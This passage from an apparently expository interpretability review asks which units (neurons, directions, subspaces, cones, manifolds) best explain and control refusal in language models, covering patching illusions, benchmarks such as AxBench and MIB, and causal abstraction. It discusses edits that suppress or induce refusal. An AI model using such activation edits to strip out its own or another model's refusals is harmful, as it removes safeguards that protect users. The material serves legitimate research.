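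Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP can also exaggerate the gaps between groups, since they keep neighbours together but preserve longer distances much less strictly. A wide gap in the plot may not reflect a wide gap or any curve in the activations. To show that refusal is nonlinear, the team would have had to compare linear and nonlinear classifiers on the full activations. They computed the difference in means but reported no separation score for it.

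The plots may not be about refusal for other reasons too. The harmful prompts came from a dataset designed for attacks on language models and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the groups probably differ in style and topic as well as harm. In the smallest Qwen model, PCA separated them best in the first of 24 layers, where wording probably matters more than a decision to refuse. The team grouped prompts by dataset, not by whether the model refused, and did not test the effect of changing activations. They also reported the best layer separately for each method, which favours methods whose scores vary more from layer to layer.

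Refusal may still turn out to be nonlinear, but the cone experiments are much better evidence than these plots that it has more than one dimension.

### Controls that could separate structure from artefact

Several of the problems above have fairly simple remedies, and most are easier to apply to a language model than to a brain.

1. Increase the number of conditions. If refusal still has about five dimensions when researchers test 50 kinds of refusal instead of 11, the limit probably belongs to the model. If the number keeps growing, the earlier limit came from the list.
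2. Match the prompts for source, length and topic, and group them by what the model did.
3. Count only dimensions that reappear in new data. Stringer's team could simply show a mouse the same image twice, but with a language model researchers need paraphrases or fresh examples.
4. Repeat the analysis on artificial activations that have the same average and correlations within each group but are otherwise random. If UMAP separates these just as well, the gap is no evidence of a curved surface.
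5. Report more than one measure of dimension, with and without subtracting the average.
6. Before claiming that a representation is curved, check whether a nonlinear classifier predicts refusals of new prompts better than a linear one does.

These controls can show that a low-dimensional structure is really in the activations, but the model might still not use it. Sadtler's experiment suggests testing this by checking whether the structure limits what the model can learn. Nadaf came close to this test by removing the persona subspace throughout harmful training, which prevented broad misalignment.

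A closer equivalent would leave the subspace in place and train the model on two new tasks of similar difficulty, one requiring activity within the subspace and the other requiring activity outside it. If the model consistently learned the first task faster, the subspace would be more than a convenient description. Researchers would have to choose tasks whose required activity affects the output about equally strongly before training, since a model may also learn slowly along a direction because its later layers barely respond to it.

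## Does successful control show that the right unit was found?

Researchers have changed how often language models refuse by editing single neurons, thousands of neurons at once, single directions and cones. Since edits to all of these units work, a successful edit doesn't show that its unit is the right one. The results are compatible because neurons write along directions that later neurons read from, so an edit to one unit usually changes the others too. Joshi and colleagues use "equivalence class" for a group of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. If the only evidence is refusal rates after an edit, the hypotheses that neurons, directions or cones are the right unit belong to the same class.

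Different vectors may also work for the same reason. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares refusal vectors from difference in means and two other methods in three models, including Qwen3 8B. The coordinates that mattered most for steering overlapped significantly between methods, while the rest of the vectors diverged. Vectors that look quite different may therefore get most of their effect from a small part they share, though the overlap doesn't show what that part represents.

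### Decoding, sufficiency, necessity and use

An imaginary model shows how many different claims the word "control" can cover. Suppose that it refuses when

u × (max(p, q) + s) ≥ 1.

Units p and q are both 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Unit t copies p, but no later layer reads t. Unit s is always 0, and unit u is always 1. The model needs u to write any reply.

| Unit | Does it reveal whether a request is harmful? | Does setting it to 1 cause refusals of harmless requests? | Does setting it to 0 stop refusals of harmful ones? |
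|---|---|---|---|
| t | Yes | No | No |
| s | No | Yes | No |
| p | Yes | Yes | No |
| u | No | No | Yes |

Probing would not distinguish t from p, steering would not distinguish s from p, and removing units one at a time would identify only u. Yet the model uses p and q to decide, because in ordinary runs their values vary with the request and determine the reply. Removing p alone changes nothing only because q is still there.

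Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, measured the gap between what can be decoded from Qwen3.5-VL-27B's layers and what the model uses. They worded each of 108 claims in three ways, and the wording affected how often the model refused. At each of the 64 layers, including the first, a simple classifier identified the wording of at least 323 of the 324 prompts.

Refusal itself became readable only in much later layers. The team scored each prompt by its projection onto a difference-in-means direction, then calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC first passed 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996–0.998 at layers 50 to 55. The classifier that separated the prompts perfectly at layer 1 had detected only their wording, so its success didn't show that refusal begins there, even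 though the model treated the wordings differently.

Accurately predicting refusal from a layer's activations did not guarantee control over it. The team copied the activations at the last two tokens from a refused version of a prompt into an answered version, and measured how much of the difference in the model's preferences for its first word this removed. For the 13 main prompts, the median was at most 3% through layer 24, 13% at layer 33, where refusal was already easy to predict, and 87–89% at layers 51 to 60. However, the patch covered only two tokens, so later layers could still draw on the original activations at earlier tokens.

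Whether an edit is sufficient also depends on where the activations start. Adding one component of the difference between two wordings restored refusal in 11 of the 13 prompts in one wording but in none in another, whose activations started further from refusal. When Xu and colleagues closed this gap by shifting the activations along a refusal direction, the edit worked in 11 prompts in that wording too.

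Tests of necessity can mislead even when removing a part affects just one behaviour. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers fully understand, a simulated microprocessor running three video games. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Each of these transistors performs a simple logical operation that the game happens to need, so it would be wrong to call them Donkey Kong transistors. The experiment correctly identified parts that the game could not run without but revealed almost nothing about how the game works.

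### Damage, recovery and redundancy

A strong edit can push activations far outside their normal range, and the resulting behaviour may reflect damage. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that removing very many autoencoder latents at once made a model's text incoherent, yet a safety classifier still labelled some of this text unsafe. In Gemma 2 2B, a second classifier agreed with the first barely more often than chance. Someone using only the first classifier would have concluded that the latents controlled refusal, when the edit had largely broken the model. Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz raised the same concern about brains in 2017, arguing that the interpretation of an experiment depends on whether the perturbation stays within the brain's own patterns of activity.

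Suddenly disabling a part can make it look more necessary than it is. Hu and colleagues, in their paper on the logic of inference, describe experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent lesions recovered. They explain that the sudden silencing also disturbed downstream circuits.

Redundancy can hide a component's contribution. When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies between inputs. A small effect may therefore mean that the head contributes little or that other components compensated for its removal.

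Removing parts in combination can distinguish these possibilities. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice that had to wait before making a planned movement. During the wait, activity in both halves of a motor area predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either half could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment alone would have shown. The same reasoning applies to the nearly independent refusal directions that had a larger effect when Wollschläger and colleagues removed several together.

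### The subspace-patching illusion

Activation patching can create unnatural activations even though it uses values from real runs, because copying only part of an activation can produce a combination that never occurs in any run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can make a direction look important even if the model does not use it.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and then computes the output

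y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The output always equals x, and the signal passes through h₃. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output, so h₁ is causally disconnected. The number h₂ is dormant, which means it is always 0 but would affect the output if changed.

Take the hidden state for x = 1, which is (1, 0, 1), and patch it with the state for x = 5, which is (5, 0, 5), along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two projections differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds

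(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0).

The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch gives perfect control over the output, although the direction has no h₃ component. It works because h₁ differs between the inputs and the patch transfers half of that difference to h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. They trained a direction in the hidden layer of one MLP block so that patching along it would make the model favour the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

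| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole hidden layer | −8 |
| The trained direction in that layer | 46.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 |

Oddly, patching one direction within the hidden layer weakened the correct preference by almost half, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Without the part that the block's output matrix ignores, the direction lost most of its effect. The matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it ignores at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such directions. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses it.

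Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as reflecting how networks ordinarily distribute information, and argue that h₃, the true path in the toy network, also fails the test. When they remove the disconnected part of h₃ and patch along the rest, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

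This result depends on whether the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is scaled up to length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse, but the patch then gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The illusory direction also passes. The toy network has only one output, so the two directions become the same once their disconnected parts are removed, and the test can't tell them apart. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes 768 numbers.

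Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the trained direction in the hidden layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this result as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component that accounts for half the shift is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

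The direction reveals something about what GPT-2 would do in an unusual state. But if the whole layer's normal activations don't shift the model towards the wrong name, that layer probably isn't where the model ordinarily stores the information. A claim to have located a refusal or a value is a claim about ordinary runs. The risk of identifying the wrong location is greatest for directions inside an MLP block that researchers train to produce an effect. Most refusal directions come from the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem.

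### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Each unit may pass a test designed for it, so it is fairer to give all of them the same test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on sets of 500 concepts in two models from 2024, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The detection test measured how well each method recognised texts that contained a concept. The steering test measured how well it brought the concept into the model's replies. A judge model rated those replies for fluency, relevance and the concept's presence, and the ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

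| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder latents with labelled data raised their detection score to 0.917 but left their steering score at 0.157. So success at one task doesn't predict success at the other well. High detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

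However, AxBench mostly compares ways of finding a direction. Apart from prompting, every method in the table detects or steers with one direction at a time, and the benchmark includes no neurons. AxBench also tested LoReFT, a finetuning method that edits activations within a larger subspace, but only on steering, where it scored 0.741, higher than any single direction. Autoencoders may also score poorly because their latents are poorly labelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each latent. Their latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. But they tested only the 50 best matches between latents and tags in each forum, so while some latents steer well, there may not be a good one for every concept a researcher might choose.

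*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared units more directly. The benchmark tests whether a method can isolate a variable that a model uses in a task, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. If a researcher replaces only that variable's value with its value from another question, the model should choose the position that was right in the other question. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace on labelled examples, did best. Autoencoder latents did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activations.

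This is good evidence against assuming that latents improve on coordinates. It is weaker evidence for subspaces, because DAS trains its subspace to produce the effect that the benchmark measures. DAS is also the method Makelov and colleagues used to find their illusory direction.

Later entries used more flexible units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that divides activation space into regions, each with its own directions. The method beat autoencoders by up to 15 points on the multiple-choice task and often steered models better too. These results suggest that one set of linear directions for the whole space is too restrictive. But a flexible method might compute a variable that the model never computes, so it needs stricter tests on new data.

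Comparisons on refusal are sensitive to the choice of baseline. Luo and colleagues compared edits to latents with edits along a refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B. The latents seemed to have more effect when both edits changed the activations by the same total amount, but the latent edit changed one layer, while the direction edit was spread over all of them. When both acted on the same layer, the direction had the larger effect at every strength tested, by up to 29 percentage points. The latents also had a large advantage in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but only against the edit to all layers, so it is unclear whether they would still have an advantage if both edits acted on the same layer.

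### The case for using several units

Perhaps no single unit is right, because researchers are asking several questions. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) defend this view using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. At the computational level, a cash register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry the tens. At the implementation level, it might do this with gears or silicon. It would be a mistake to ask whether the register really works by carrying digits or by moving gears, since both descriptions can be true.

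For refusal, the computational question is which requests a model declines. An algorithmic question is whether the model combines harm and lack of knowledge into one score, and directions and subspaces are natural units for studying this. An implementation question is which neurons and attention heads produce that score. He et al. argue that each level contributes something the others lack and limits what can be true at the others. Mueller et al. likewise hold, in their survey of causal units, that the best unit depends on the goals of the study.

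As with the value directions, researchers can calculate the projection onto a direction exactly by adding up the neurons' contributions, but they can't recover each neuron's activation from the projection alone. For example, the activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all have a projection of 2.83 onto (1, 1)/√2.

Causal abstraction tests whether a simpler description matches a network. Suppose the description is that a network refuses if a request is harmful or if the network lacks the knowledge to answer. A researcher assigns a subspace of the network's activations to each of these two variables, then patches the harm subspace from a harmful request into a harmless one. If the description is right, the network should now refuse. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network behaves as the description predicts. Even a score of 100% supports the description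 only for the kinds of swaps that the researcher made.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, translated between much more distant levels. Adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same result for "dogs chase cats", so a plain sum cannot represent who is chasing whom. They therefore described each activation as a sum of pairs, each of which binds a word to its role in the sentence:

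W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ is a vector for the word, rᵢ is a vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b convert the sum into the network's coordinates.

A network's behaviour barely changed when the researchers replaced its representations with the output of this equation. This held for seven language models, including GPT-OSS 20B. They could also edit the representation of a sentence about a clever doctor helping a lawyer so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The equation also worked for words in roles they never had in the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. These experiments did not test values, but a model that judges a story about harm also needs to represent who did what to whom.

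### How to choose between units

An obvious objection is that this pluralism lets researchers defend any unit, whatever the results, by changing the question afterward. A researcher who chose neurons that fail to predict refusals could say that the question was really about wording, and one who chose a direction that has side effects could say that it was only meant for monitoring.

Researchers should first decide which question they want to answer, then rank the units by how well each one helps answer it. Three criteria are especially useful.

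- **Prediction on unseen cases.** The unit should predict behaviour, or the effects of an edit, for kinds of prompts that played no part in finding it. The test with "scientist" is a good example.
- **Selectivity.** Changing the unit should change the behaviour in question and little else. If two edits reduce refusals equally, but one costs 1 point on a mathematics test and the other costs 10, the first is more selective.
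- **Simplicity.** Of two units that do equally well, the better one takes less information to specify. A neuron needs only its layer and its position there. A direction in a stream of width 4,096 needs 4,096 numbers, and a five-dimensional subspace needs about five times as many. A list of 20,000 neurons is therefore not simpler than a direction just because each neuron is.

Suppose a direction predicts 90% of refusals on new kinds of requests, and a five-dimensional subspace predicts 91%. The direction is the better unit for predicting refusals, because one percentage point hardly justifies four more dimensions. Now suppose the direction correctly predicts which reason the model will give 40% of the time, and the subspace does so 80% of the time. The subspace is clearly better for that purpose. The ranking depends on what is being predicted, but in each case different results could have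 favoured the other unit.

It also matters whether repeating the analysis finds the same unit. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can find different latents while the subspaces those latents occupy stay much the same. If so, an explanation in terms of the subspace is more likely to hold across repeated analyses than one in terms of individual latents.

The table shows what each unit currently offers for three common purposes.

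| Unit | Monitoring | Intervention | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron or set of neurons | Cheap to read, but a neuron may raise false alarms if it responds to other common inputs | Precise, but other components may compensate | Shows which parts of the network do the work; hard to follow when there are thousands |
| Direction | A good first choice for yes-or-no properties, if it works on new kinds of prompts | Strong control over refusal, sometimes with side effects | Describes how strongly a property is present, but not the reasons behind it |
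| Subspace or cone | Can distinguish kinds of refusal, but needs more data | Can cover routes that one direction misses; trained subspaces may have effects the model doesn't normally use | Best suited to differences between reasons for refusing |
| Manifold | Useful for ordered quantities such as dates; little evidence for values | Can keep activations closer to their normal range | Needed only if a flat subspace fails to describe the activity |
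| Trajectory | Can catch signals that fade before the last token | Helps to show when an edit will have an effect | Needed if timing or order matters; no one has yet shown that refusal follows a general dynamical rule |
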